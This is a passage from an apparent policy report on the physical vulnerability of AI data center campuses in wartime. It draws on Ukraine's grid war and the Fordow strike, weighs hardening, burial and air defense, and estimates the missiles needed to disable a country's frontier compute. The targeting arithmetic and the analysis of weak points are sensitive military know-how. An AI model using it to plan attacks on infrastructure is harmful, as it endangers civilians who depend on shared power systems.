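The attacks also became more frequent. The UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026) counts at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities from October 2025 to March 2026, or 2.3 a day. Shakhova's *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September* (2026) reports more than 350 attacks on energy infrastructure in September and October 2026, about 6 a day. Мирний's *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine's energy grid in a single week* (2026) covers one week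 of November, when the rate was 18 a day. The UN and the Ukrainian government may define an attack differently, so the increase since last winter is uncertain, but the rise within the autumn is probably real.

Ukraine completely lost about 350 of the roughly 800 pieces of equipment damaged in September and October. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that repair crews have to stop work during air raids, and that repeat strikes sometimes damage equipment before crews finish repairing it. Oleksandr Danylyuk, an associate fellow at the British defense institute RUSI, judges that the attacks are overwhelming Ukraine's ability to make repairs, as quoted in ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026).

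### What an AI campus would lose

A large AI campus is in some ways easier to cut off than a city. A hypothetical campus with 500 megawatts of IT power draws about 650 megawatts, as much as 540,000 average American homes, all at one site. A collection of small emergency generators can't easily replace that much. In 2025 the Ukrainian energy company DTEK opened a battery system, spread over six sites, that can supply 200 megawatts for two hours, which is less than a third of the campus's load.

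An attack that destroyed transformers could cause a long outage. Manufacturers usually build the largest ones to order, and in recent years American buyers have often waited two years or more. A company or utility with other campuses under construction might not have to wait that long, because it could divert some of the transformers it has on order to the damaged site. China makes most of its own transformers, while the United States imports many of its largest ones, so China could probably replace them faster.

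These difficulties apply to an attack on one campus's connection. Causing a national shortage would be a very inefficient way to stop AI. In January 2026 Ukraine could supply 61 percent of the electricity it needed. American demand peaks at roughly 750 gigawatts, so a shortage as severe would leave about 460:

750 gigawatts × (11 ÷ 18) ≈ 460 gigawatts

The 60 American AI sites on Epoch AI's September list would need at most 17 gigawatts, including cooling. The US government could keep them running with less than 4 percent of the remaining supply if the lines to them still worked. China's peak demand is about twice America's and its AI sites use less power, so its government would need less than 1 percent.

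Utilities normally restore power to hospitals and waterworks before other customers. In a conflict over AI, a government might give its AI campuses the same priority. The shortage would then fall on homes and factories, and the campuses would be among the last sites to shut down.

### On-site power and surviving chips

Many new AI campuses have their own gas turbines, or plan to, mainly because getting a grid connection can take years. A campus that can run entirely on its turbines would lose little if an attacker cut it off from the grid. It would still need gas, but Ukraine's experience suggests that a country can replace much of its lost gas supply with imports. An attacker could strike the turbines, but they are usually on or next to the campus, so this would amount to attacking the campus directly.

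Batteries and diesel generators are more limited. Batteries typically last minutes or a few hours, long enough to start the generators or shut the computers down safely. Data centers with diesel backup often store enough fuel for a day or two and then need deliveries. Some AI developers don't pay for full backup, because a training run can stop and resume later without harming anyone.

That tolerance is the main weakness of an attack through the power supply, because the chips normally survive a power cut and the run can continue from its saved progress. Suppose a campus has no backup power and suffers the same outages as Ukrainian households. If saving and restarting take no time, a training run that needs 100 days of computing would take this long:

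| Outages | Hours with power per day | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian average in 2025 | 18.7 | 129 days |
| Parts of Kyiv, January 2026 | 7 | 343 days |
| Kyiv, at the lowest reported supply | 1.5–2 | 1,200–1,600 days |

Restarting a large cluster several times a week would add to these times, and frequent outages could wear out some equipment. But in the first row, which represents a year of attacks on an entire country, the delay is only 29 days. To cause a delay of several years, the attacker would have to spend several years keeping the campus as short of power as Kyiv was at its worst. The developer could also move work or chips to sites that still had power.

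### Who would go without electricity

Attacks on energy facilities can kill fairly few people immediately. In the nine waves of attacks in 2024, UN monitors recorded at least 18 civilians killed and 84 injured near the strikes. Losing electricity harms many more people for much longer. In the winter of 2025–26, when temperatures fell below −20°C, hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians lost their heating, some of them for weeks. Outages also cut off water in tall buildings, disrupted health care and closed schools.

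By comparison, a direct attack on a remote AI campus would endanger its staff and neighbors and interrupt any public services that ran on its computers, but it would leave the heating on in nearby towns. An attack on a power line or substation that served only the campus might harm even fewer people, perhaps nobody if no crew was there. If the same equipment also served a city, the attack would cut off the city's power too, and the city's outage might last longer if the government reconnected the campus first.

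Attacking a data center's power supply therefore isn't always milder than attacking the building, even though the ladder treats the two as equivalent. How mild it is depends on how much of the power system the attacker has to damage. On-site turbines and multiple grid connections increase that amount, so attacking the grid would harm civilians most and affect AI least at the campuses best prepared for an outage.

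### One attack or a campaign

The attack of February 7 halved Ukraine's nuclear output almost immediately, but crews soon repaired one of the substations that connect the nuclear plants to the grid. Most of the lasting effect of Russia's campaign has come from repeated attacks. An attacker who wanted to keep AI campuses without power would probably also have to strike repeatedly. If each connection took two months to restore, keeping the 13 largest American sites without power for a year would take six attacks on each, or 78 in all, even if none had its own generators. The owners would also respond to the attacks by adding turbines and storing spare transformers.

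Destroying the chips would take more force at the start, but the effect would last until the owner could replace them. The advantage of a power cut is that the owner can undo it. If an attacker only wanted to stop a training run for a few weeks while the two governments negotiated, it could leave hardware worth billions of dollars intact and offer to let repairs go ahead in return for an agreement. Russia's campaign provides little evidence about whether this would work, since Russia has used the blackouts to wear Ukraine down over several years and has kept attacking the repairs.

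## Underground sites, concrete and air defense

Ukraine's concrete shelters have protected transformers from debris and drones. Data center owners could build similar shelters, add spare equipment, acquire air defenses, build underground or try to hide their sites. These measures can make a site much harder to disable, but several work less well at gigawatt campuses than at small sites.

### Stronger buildings and spare equipment

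Data centers have a good deal of physical security, nearly all of it meant to stop people. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) lists blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, cameras, fences and vehicle barriers. Owners install them mainly to guard against car bombs and smuggled explosives. A security consultant told Jones that protection against missiles had not been the top priority.

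Ordinary walls and roofs offer little protection even against cheap weapons. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, the head of the power company Constellation asks who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can take out, though this exaggerates the danger to a large campus with several buildings.

Concrete walls and earth banks would help most against near misses, as similar barriers have in Ukraine, and against small drones. They would do much less against a large missile that came through the roof.

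Reinforcing a campus with concrete is probably affordable. Buildings, land and utility works account for about $6 billion of the $19 billion cost of the hypothetical 500-megawatt campus. If reinforcement raised that $6 billion by a fifth, the whole campus would cost about 6 percent more. Adding concrete to a finished campus takes longer than including it in the design.

Owners can also separate equipment so that one fire or explosion doesn't reach all of it. Lefdal, a data center in a former Norwegian mine, put its transformers in separate halls inside the mountain to keep out intruders and drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. A surface site can use several widely spaced buildings, each with its own power and cooling. An attacker then has to hit more points to disable the site, though the spacing doesn't stop any weapon.

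Spare capacity shortens the outage after a successful attack. Suppose the owner of the 500-megawatt campus built an extra 50-megawatt building elsewhere, with power and cooling but no chips. At the average American construction cost, it would add about 3 percent to the cost of the campus:

50 megawatts × $11.7 million = $585 million

If an attack wrecked a building of that size on the campus but spared its chips, the owner could move them to a spare building. But the owner would have to build the spare before the attack, and a new data center takes one and a half to three years to build.

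### Air defense

Air defense can stop a weapon before it reaches the site, and in the Gulf it stopped most of them. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6. Only 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones got through. At those rates, an attacker would have to launch about 15 missiles or 21 drones for each one that arrived:

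2,201 ÷ 150 ≈ 15 missiles

5,208 ÷ 253 ≈ 21 drones

Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible". The figures support this less well than they seem to, because they are averages over every kind of target in the region during a campaign of more than two months. An attacker who fired the same weapons at one campus in a single night might exhaust its defenses. The few drones that got through also included those that disabled Amazon's data centers.

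Jensen and Atalan (2026), in *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, find that Ukraine has been intercepting a falling share of Russia's ballistic missiles and that the trend seems to be getting worse in 2026. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* explains that cheap drones, even when they miss, use up expensive interceptors and force the defender to spread its equipment over a wider area.

A government can give data centers their own air defenses or include them in the system that protects the whole country. Soliman expects national coverage to cost more, since a single site is easier to defend than a country. With dedicated defenses, the government has to choose which sites to protect. A 50-megawatt data center may serve local businesses, while a 5-gigawatt cluster could train frontier models for several countries.

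The main obstacle to defending a big campus from missiles is the supply of batteries, rather than money. A battery of Patriots, the main American system against ballistic missiles, costs about $1 billion with its interceptors, about 5 percent as much as the 500-megawatt campus. In June 2025, two American batteries with about 44 soldiers stayed behind to defend Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar from Iranian missiles, alongside Qatari crews. Putting two batteries at each of the 60 American sites on Epoch AI's September list would take 120, more than the US Army has, and new ones take years to arrive. The government could probably defend the dozen largest campuses if it gave them priority over military bases and cities.

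### What burial costs

Enough rock or concrete overhead will stop drones and most missiles. Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers, told Jones that new underground space for data centers costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as building on the surface. Hall also estimated that construction takes more than three years.

For an AI campus, the extra cost is smaller than it sounds. Lefdal's first two phases are designed for 200 megawatts in 120,000 square meters, or 600 square meters per megawatt. At that density, the 500-megawatt campus would need 300,000 square meters, or 3.2 million square feet. Building it underground would cost $3.2 billion more than building on the surface, by Hall's estimate:

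3.2 million square feet × ($2,000 − $1,000) = $3.2 billion

That is about 17 percent of the campus's cost, since burial doesn't make the chips more expensive. Denser racks would need less space and reduce the difference further. But Hall's figures come from smaller projects, and difficult rock or cooling could add a lot to the cost.

The delay might matter more to a developer than the cost. American capacity is growing so fast that a company waiting an extra year for an underground site could fall far behind its competitors. Few companies have chosen to build underground. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist quoted by Jones, calls copying data to another region the cheapest way to protect it. Copying protects a model's weights but can't replace 500 megawatts of lost chips.

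### Buried data centers that exist

Underground sites are a small but growing niche, mostly in old mines and bunkers in North America and Northern Europe, according to District Energy (2026). One of the best known is Pionen, which the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs in a Cold War civil defense bunker nearly 100 feet below Stockholm. Three larger sites give an idea of how much power such places use:

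| Underground site | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | 37 MW | Operating in March 2026, with 43 MW more under construction |
| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | 40 MW | Total potential, not necessarily in use |
| Tencent Qixing, Guizhou | Perhaps 15–25 MW in the tunnels | Complete since 2020 |

The figures for Lefdal come from 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed to buy a majority stake in it. Other figures for the site are much higher because they include planned capacity. DatacenterDynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* calls it potentially Europe's largest data center, with up to 200 megawatts. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025) describes a later phase that would add another 200. Almost nine years after the site opened, less than a tenth of the 400 megawatts was operating.

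Iron Mountain's site is in a former limestone mine. Gaus reported for the property news site Bisnow that the mine site's total potential capacity is 40 megawatts.

The Tencent figure is a rough estimate, based on room for 50,000 servers that each use 300 to 500 watts. According to China Daily's *Gui'an's Tencent Qixing Data Center wins National Quality Engineering Award* (2024), the tunnels cover about 30,000 square meters. Workers dug them in four months, but the whole project lasted from September 2017 to July 2020 and cost 820 million yuan, or roughly $120 million. Digging therefore took up a small part of the construction time, at least at this scale.

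Tencent designed its Guizhou data center to survive attack. Vertiv's *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*, a contractor's case study, says the site meets a high national civil air defense standard and has a system against intruding drones. But its main purpose was to store data safely. Tencent's founder said the company would keep its "most vital data" there, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. The complex can hold 300,000 servers, but only a sixth of them are in the tunnels, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023).

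Reports from 2018 also described plans for a Huawei data center in caves nearby, though Chinese television showed only an untouched hill. Huawei's largest data center is now in the same district, but it is a town-like complex above ground, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). Huawei may also have built in the caves, but the 2018 plans are weak evidence that it did.

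None of these sites is known to hold a large AI cluster. Lefdal hosts Olivia, Norway's national supercomputer for research and AI, which has 304 Nvidia chips and draws 219 kilowatts. That is less than 1/5,000 of the IT power of Colossus 2.

### Why heat limits buried sites

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, because they do no lasting physical work and their signals carry very little energy. A site that draws 1 gigawatt therefore has to get rid of about 1 gigawatt of heat for as long as it runs.

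The surrounding rock can't absorb that much. To take in one day's heat while warming by 20°C, granite would need a volume of about 2 million cubic meters:

(10^9 watts × 86,400 seconds) ÷ (2.2 × 10^6 joules per cubic meter per degree × 20 degrees) ≈ 2 million cubic meters

The next day would require about as much again, and rock conducts heat too slowly for the warmth to spread far. Caves and mines are naturally cool, which helps small data centers, but one this large must move its heat outside.

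Lefdal uses cold water from a fjord. On one of its levels, 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 megawatts each can remove 90 megawatts of heat. A 1-gigawatt site would need about 133 such exchangers. If the cooling water warmed by 10°C, the site would need about 24 cubic meters of it per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. Few places have both a suitable mountain and that much cold water. Elsewhere the heat has to go into the air, through cooling towers or large banks of fans that need open air around them.

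Electricity also has to reach the underground computers. Putting a power plant underground with them would make the heat problem worse, because gas and nuclear plants give off about one to two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity. A gas plant would also need air and an exhaust.

A 1-gigawatt site would equal 27 Lefdals by current operating capacity, or about 12 once Lefdal's current construction is finished. But heat is much less of an obstacle for medium-sized sites. Lefdal's 80 megawatts could run about 94,000 H100e with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, which is more than Huawei has at Horinger, or closer to 40,000 with Huawei's chips. A country that wanted protected AI compute could probably get it more easily from ten or twenty buried sites of that size than from one buried gigawatt campus.

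An attacker that couldn't reach buried chips could still stop them by damaging cooling equipment or power lines on the surface. As with attacks on a power grid, keeping the site shut down would probably take repeated strikes, so burial would make a lasting outage much harder to cause.

### Hiding a large site

Underground construction is hard to conceal. If the buried 500-megawatt campus had 300,000 square meters of floor space and averaged 5 meters in height, workers would have to remove 1.5 million cubic meters of rock, or about 4 million tonnes. That would take 200,000 loads in 20-tonne trucks, or about 270 a day for two years. Using an existing mine would avoid most of the digging, but the site would still need power lines, cooling equipment and deliveries of servers.

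Iran couldn't hide the construction of Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. In 2009 an officer at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency saw photographs of what looked like a major building project there (Lopez, 2025, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*). The officer and a colleague then studied the site for 15 years.

Once a large site is running, its heat makes it easier to find. Satellite images would show cooling fans on a hillside as clearly as fans on a roof. A site that released its heat into a large river or the sea would need fewer fans, but it would still need power lines. Planners could pass these off as lines for a factory or a mine, though not easily if they carried a gigawatt.

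Greenery over a roof may hide a building from a casual observer but not from a government that has been watching the project. The Tencent case study calls the Guizhou site highly concealed, but state television showed its tunnels nationwide before it opened.

Small clusters are far easier to hide. A cluster of 5,000 H100e, enough to break the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would need 4 to 10 megawatts, depending on the chips. A cluster that size would fit in an old bunker or an ordinary data center in a city. Concealment might therefore defeat an attempt to destroy every forbidden cluster in a country, but it would do little to protect the largest campuses.

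### What it took to attack Fordow

On June 22, 2025, the United States bombed Iran's Fordow site, whose enrichment halls were reportedly under 80 to 90 meters of rock. The strike used the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb with a hardened case that lets it pass through rock and concrete before it explodes at a chosen depth. Six B-2 bombers dropped twelve of these bombs on Fordow, and a seventh dropped two on the Natanz enrichment site, according to Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon* (2025). The operation involved 125 aircraft.

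The bombs entered through ventilation shafts after the first ones had removed the concrete covers, so none had to break through 80 meters of rock (Lerner 2026, *Why Last Year's Bunker-Buster Success May Not Be Repeated At Pickaxe*). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that blast and pressure then ripped through the tunnels and destroyed equipment. Computers would probably have fared no better than centrifuges. But an attacker might not find such a direct way into a newer site, and might not have 15 years to look for one.

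American officials disagreed about the damage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear capabilities, and Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service, reported that they had set the program back years. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked within days, put the delay at only a few months. Caine said the weapons had worked as designed but left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. In July, the office that had helped create the bomb was still waiting for a full assessment, according to The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future*.

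The disagreement was partly about what counts as success. The bombs could wreck the plant without destroying uranium that Iran had already enriched. After five more months of American and Israeli attacks, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026) reported that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough material for up to ten bombs after further processing. Similarly, an attacker could destroy the chips that trained an AI model and still miss a copy of the weights somewhere else.

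The United States has few of these bombs. Forecast International estimated that fewer than six remained after the strike. The estimate seems to come from subtracting the 14 used from a 2015 stock of 20, so it could be too low if the Air Force bought more after 2015. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon to Restock Massive Ordinance Penetrator Bombs Dropped by B-2s on Iran* (2026) says that neither the total built nor the number remaining is clear. The Air Force is paying Boeing more than $100 million for replacements, whose tail kits are due to arrive from January 2028.

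If China put ten AI sites as deep as Fordow and each took twelve bombs to disable, the United States would need 120 bombs, six times its 2015 stock. A B-2 carries two, so the attack would take 60 bomber loads, and the Air Force has only 19 B-2s. It could buy more bombs, which are cheap compared with a data center, but the bombers would be much harder to replace. Each bomb would cost about $9 million if the $123 million the Pentagon asked to move for replacements in 2025 bought 14 of them.

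Deeper sites and new bombs could make Fordow a poor guide within a few years. Iran has been building a site at Pickaxe Mountain that may be under 80 to 145 meters of rock, according to Lerner. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has hurried to test weapons that may reach deeper than the GBU-57. The Pentagon is also developing a successor that weighs no more than 22,000 pounds, which smaller bombers might be able to carry.

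### Changes of design since the 2026 attacks

The United Arab Emirates originally planned its largest AI project as a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. The project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, four people familiar with it told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

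According to three sources in the same report, the redesign includes air defenses, including interceptors and jamming equipment. The report says that blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling are also likely, and that officials are considering building some data centers underground and putting the ones with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The mountain sites would fit the limits on heat, because a site for sensitive data can be far smaller than one for training frontier models.

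These are mostly intentions. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. G42, which leads the project, said only that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Despite its headline, *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports only that the country is considering such a move.

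The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, is expected to go ahead at its original site with some added protection. The location became public in April, when Iran released a video that threatened the site and included a map. Dispersal will therefore come too late for the first gigawatt. If the other 4 gigawatts were split equally among eight sites, each would still be a 500-megawatt campus, too large to bury easily.

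According to The National (2026), Soliman expects the Iranian threat to lead to underground data centers elsewhere in the Gulf and notes that Ukraine has doubled its data center capacity while under attack.

American and Chinese sites have been under less pressure to change because no one has bombed them. Vogt and Kollars argue in a Modern War Institute article that American defense planners will have to think about protection if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen very large campuses. They also report that 67 percent of planned American data centers are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Those areas have more room to separate buildings and install air defenses. The United States looks less prepared near cities. Axios reports that past drone scares exposed a lack of countermeasures in the suburbs.

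## How many weapons a full strike would take

The United States used twelve of its heaviest bombs on Fordow, a single buried plant. Disabling most of a country's frontier compute would mean hitting many more targets, most of them above ground. No official estimate of the number of weapons is public, but multiplying three quantities gives a rough one:

Weapons = sites × aim points per site × weapons per aim point

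The example below uses round numbers and describes no real facility.

### A worked example

A weapon disables its aim point only if it arrives and then does enough damage. Let *q* be the arrival rate and *p* the chance that a weapon that arrives does the job. One weapon then succeeds with probability *pq*, and *n* weapons all fail with probability (1 − *pq*)^*n*. An attacker who wants a chance of success *P* at each aim point therefore needs:

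n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − pq)

Suppose the attacker wants a 90 percent chance at each aim point, 80 percent of weapons arrive, and 70 percent of those do enough damage:

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8

That rounds up to three weapons. If better air defenses cut the arrival rate to 40 percent, the answer is about seven. With ten aim points at each site, the totals are:

| Arrival rate | Weapons per aim point | 30 sites | 96 sites |
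|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 900 | 2,880 |
| 40% | 7 | 2,100 | 6,720 |

The figure of 30 sites falls between the 13 that held half of tracked American capacity in September 2026 and the 42 that held 90 percent. The figure of 96 comes from Epoch AI's worldwide list, which had that many entries in late November. Here it represents a single country whose compute is more dispersed, or one whose smaller sites the attacker also wants to hit.

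Three weapons per aim point, enough for at least a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, would still leave about 26 of the 300 aim points at the 30 sites standing. The 30 largest American sites had roughly 9 gigawatts of IT power in September, or 30 megawatts per aim point in this example. The surviving aim points would therefore have nearly 800 megawatts in total, about as much as one of today's five largest sites, though scattered. The sites that the attacker did not target would have another 3 gigawatts.

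Three weapons per aim point give only a 41 percent chance of disabling all ten aim points at a site. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes six weapons per aim point, or 1,800 for the 30 sites. A 90 percent chance of disabling every aim point at all 30 sites takes ten per aim point, or 3,000. An attacker trying to enforce something like MIRI's treaty limit would be closer to needing every aim point disabled than one trying to interrupt a single training run.

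The formula also assumes that each weapon succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a whole salvo can fail for the same reason, such as jamming or a mistake about what is inside a building, and firing more weapons at the wrong building doesn't help.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were in the 900-weapon case.

| Assumption, with its original value | A lower total | A higher total |
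|---|---|---|
| Sites (30) | 390 with 13 sites | 2,880 with 96 |
| Aim points per site (10) | 270 with 3 | 2,700 with 30 |
| Wanted chance of success (90%) | 300 with 50% | 1,800 with 99% |
| Chance that an arriving weapon succeeds (70%) | 600 with 90% | 2,100 with 35% |
| Arrival rate (80%) | 600 with 100% | 2,100 with 40% |

The number of aim points per site matters most over these ranges and is the hardest to estimate from public information. A campus might have a few large buildings or dozens of smaller ones, and a fire might spread through a hall or stop at the first wall. Ten aim points is probably too many for a typical 150-megawatt site and too few for some gigawatt campuses.

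The arrival rate could matter even more if defenses were very good. About 7 percent of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at the Gulf in the spring of 2026 got through. At that rate, the attacker would need 46 weapons per aim point, or 13,800 for the 30 sites. But the 7 percent rate is for Iranian missiles against some of the best-defended airspace in the world, and few data centers in the American interior have any missile defense nearby. For missiles with enough range to reach them, an arrival rate of 80 percent may even be too low.

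Dispersal doesn't always raise the number of weapons needed. If an owner spreads a ten-building campus across ten states, there are still ten aim points, and the formula gives 30 weapons either way. The attacker does have to find and reach ten sites instead of one, and the attack covers much more of the country. Dispersal raises the number of weapons when the owner also adds buildings, or when it separates equipment that a single hit would have disabled together.

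### Hardened sites and repeat attacks

Suppose the owners reinforce ten of the 30 sites, so that an arriving weapon is half as likely to disable its aim point. Those ten sites then require 700 weapons instead of 300, and the total rises from 900 to 1,300. If the same ten sites also get air defenses that halve the share of weapons that arrive, they require 1,600 and the total rises to 2,200, more than double the original 900.

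Ordinary missiles can't reach deeply buried computers, however many the attacker fires, and the United States has few bombs that can.

Repairs would raise the total over time. If owners restored a third of the aim points every three months, the attacker would need another 300 weapons each quarter to disable them again, bringing the first-year total to 1,800. The American list also gained 33 operating sites in the year to September 2026. Hitting that many new sites at the same rate would take another 990 weapons, for a total of about 2,800. Construction would probably slow under attack, so 990 is a high estimate.

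An attacker with more time could fire fewer weapons at the start, check the damage after each round, and fire again only at what had survived. It would then need about 540 weapons on average, rather than 900, to disable all 300 aim points. But the attack would take days, and the country under attack could use that time to move equipment, strengthen its defenses or retaliate.

These totals don't include the weapons and aircraft needed to get past air defenses. Most of the aircraft in the operation against Fordow supported the bombers.

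### American stocks after the Iran war

The United States has enough long-range missiles for the smaller versions of this strike. The three types below are its main weapons for attacking ground targets from beyond the reach of air defenses. The Tomahawk is a cruise missile fired from ships and submarines, the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM) is a stealthy cruise missile launched from aircraft, and the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) is a ballistic missile fired from army launchers. Stocks are classified, so the figures are estimates by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, as reported in Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026).

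| Missile | Stock before the 2026 Iran war | Used by the April ceasefire | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 3,100+ | 1,000+ | About 2,100 |
| JASSM | 4,400 | 1,100+ | About 3,300 |
| PrSM | 90 | 40–70 | 20–50 |

That leaves about 5,400 missiles. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that the United States used about a third of its initial stocks of Tomahawks and JASSMs, which would leave about 5,000. A 900-weapon strike would use 18 percent of that 5,000, and a 2,880-weapon strike 58 percent. The largest total in the first table, 6,720, is more than the United States had left by either estimate.

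The current number of missiles is uncertain because fighting continued after the April ceasefire while factories delivered new ones. Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) cites a Reuters report from August that the war had used up virtually all PrSMs and their older, shorter-range predecessors. In November, Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, an update for CSIS, judged that some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short. Fletcher (2026), in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*, reports that the same analysis found American forces might have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles.

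Money is not the main limit. Tomahawks and JASSMs each cost about $2.6 million, so 900 would cost $2.3 billion and 2,880 would cost $7.5 billion. Either total is much less than the $19 billion cost of one hypothetical 500-megawatt campus. The United States used $24 billion worth of major munitions in seven weeks, according to *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, Fortune, 2026).

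Replacing the missiles takes years, even after they are funded. Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, found that Raytheon had recently been making fewer than 200 Tomahawks a year because past orders were small. The Navy asked for 785 in its 2027 budget, but the first aren't expected until March 2030, and the stock won't return to its prewar level until late that year. Hill (2026), in *US expands Tomahawk production with $23bn contract*, reports that Raytheon won a $22.9 billion production contract in August 2026 and aims to make more than 1,000 a year.

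JASSM is better supplied, since the Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for a decade and many are still on order. In May, Park expected its stock to recover within several months to a year. Small Wars Journal gives a four-year delivery time for the same missile, but that seems to cover a new order from budget to last delivery. At recent rates the two production lines together make perhaps 700 missiles a year for American forces, so even a 900-weapon strike would use more than a year's output.

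Foreign customers want some of that output too. Japan is waiting for 400 Tomahawks, and allies have ordered nearly 1,200 JASSMs in the past five years.

The biggest competing demand for these missiles is a possible war over Taiwan. A strike on Chinese data centers could start that war, or a wider one, and the United States would then need the missiles it had just fired. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* judges that even before the fighting with Iran, American stocks were too small for a war with China. *Out of Ammo* (2026), by a Council on Foreign Relations study group, concludes that the United States no longer has the weapons, or the factories, to counter China's growing arsenal. Using a fifth of the remaining long-range missiles on data centers would be a serious sacrifice, and using more than half would be hard to justify unless the government thought the AI project was a greater danger than losing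 the war.

The Pentagon has already sent some weapons it had stored in Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026).

### Reaching inland China

The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 39 days, or about 333 a day. At that rate, striking 300 aim points would take about one day. But the roughly 2,100 Tomahawks and JASSMs fired at Iran can have hit only a minority of those targets. Once American forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defense, they switched to cheap short-range bombs. A bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000 and carries the same 1,000-pound payload as a JASSM, but the aircraft has to fly much closer to the target.

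China has far stronger air defenses than Iran had. To use cheap bombs on Chinese data centers, the United States would first have to overcome those defenses over much of the country, which would itself be a major war. Otherwise, it would have to rely on long-range missiles, and some of China's western computing hubs are about 1,000 kilometers from the sea. Public estimates of the Tomahawk's range are about 1,600 kilometers, so ships would have to come fairly near the coast, within range of Chinese anti-ship missiles. The longer-range version of the JASSM in service flies roughly 900 kilometers, so most aircraft carrying it would have to enter defended airspace to reach the farthest sites. B-2 bombers can fly through strong defenses, but the Air Force has few of them.

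The number of missiles that can be launched at once is another limit. CSIS estimates that a destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks, and it has to return to port to reload. A salvo of 900 would need at least 15 ships carrying 61 each, or a mix of ships, submarines and bombers. China would probably notice a force of that size gathering.

The United States could attack a limited number of large Chinese campuses with conventional weapons, but doing so would carry considerable risk and heavily deplete its stocks. Attacking hundreds of small clusters as well would take many more missiles.

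### China's shorter conventional reach

China would find it much harder to attack the United States in the same way. It has more missiles than the United States for a war in its own region, but very few conventional ones with the range to reach American data centers. Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), gave Congress 2025 figures for China's Rocket Force (Adams, in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*). The ranges below are standard for each class.

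| Type | Number | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 900 | Under 1,000 km |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,300 | 1,000–3,000 km |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 550 | 3,000–5,500 km |
| Ground-launched cruise | 300 | Varies, but regional |
| Intercontinental ballistic | 400 | Over 5,500 km |

The first four types total 3,050 missiles, more than the 2,880 weapons the strike requires, but none of them can cross the Pacific to the American mainland. The intercontinental missiles can, but they normally carry nuclear warheads.

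The main exception is the DF-27. The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on China's military gives it a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the upper figure covers Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental United States, and that the missile can attack both land targets and ships. Seven months earlier, DIA's *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025) described a shorter reach, saying that China might have deployed a conventional hypersonic weapon that could reach Alaska.

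Even a range of 8,000 kilometers is too short for most of the targets. The five states with the most AI sites, including Texas and Ohio, are all about 10,000 kilometers or more from Beijing. Neither the Pentagon's published summary figures nor Adams's testimony gives a separate count of DF-27s, but even the smallest strike in the example would take hundreds of them.

Some published totals make China's conventional reach look much larger. American intelligence agencies count more than 3,000 foreign missiles that can reach US soil and expect more than 16,000 by 2035, according to The Washington Times (2026). The numbers in DIA's 2025 assessment add up to almost the same totals, so the two counts probably have the same origin. China's share today is about 2,070:

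400 intercontinental + 72 submarine-launched + 600 hypersonic + 1,000 cruise ≈ 2,070

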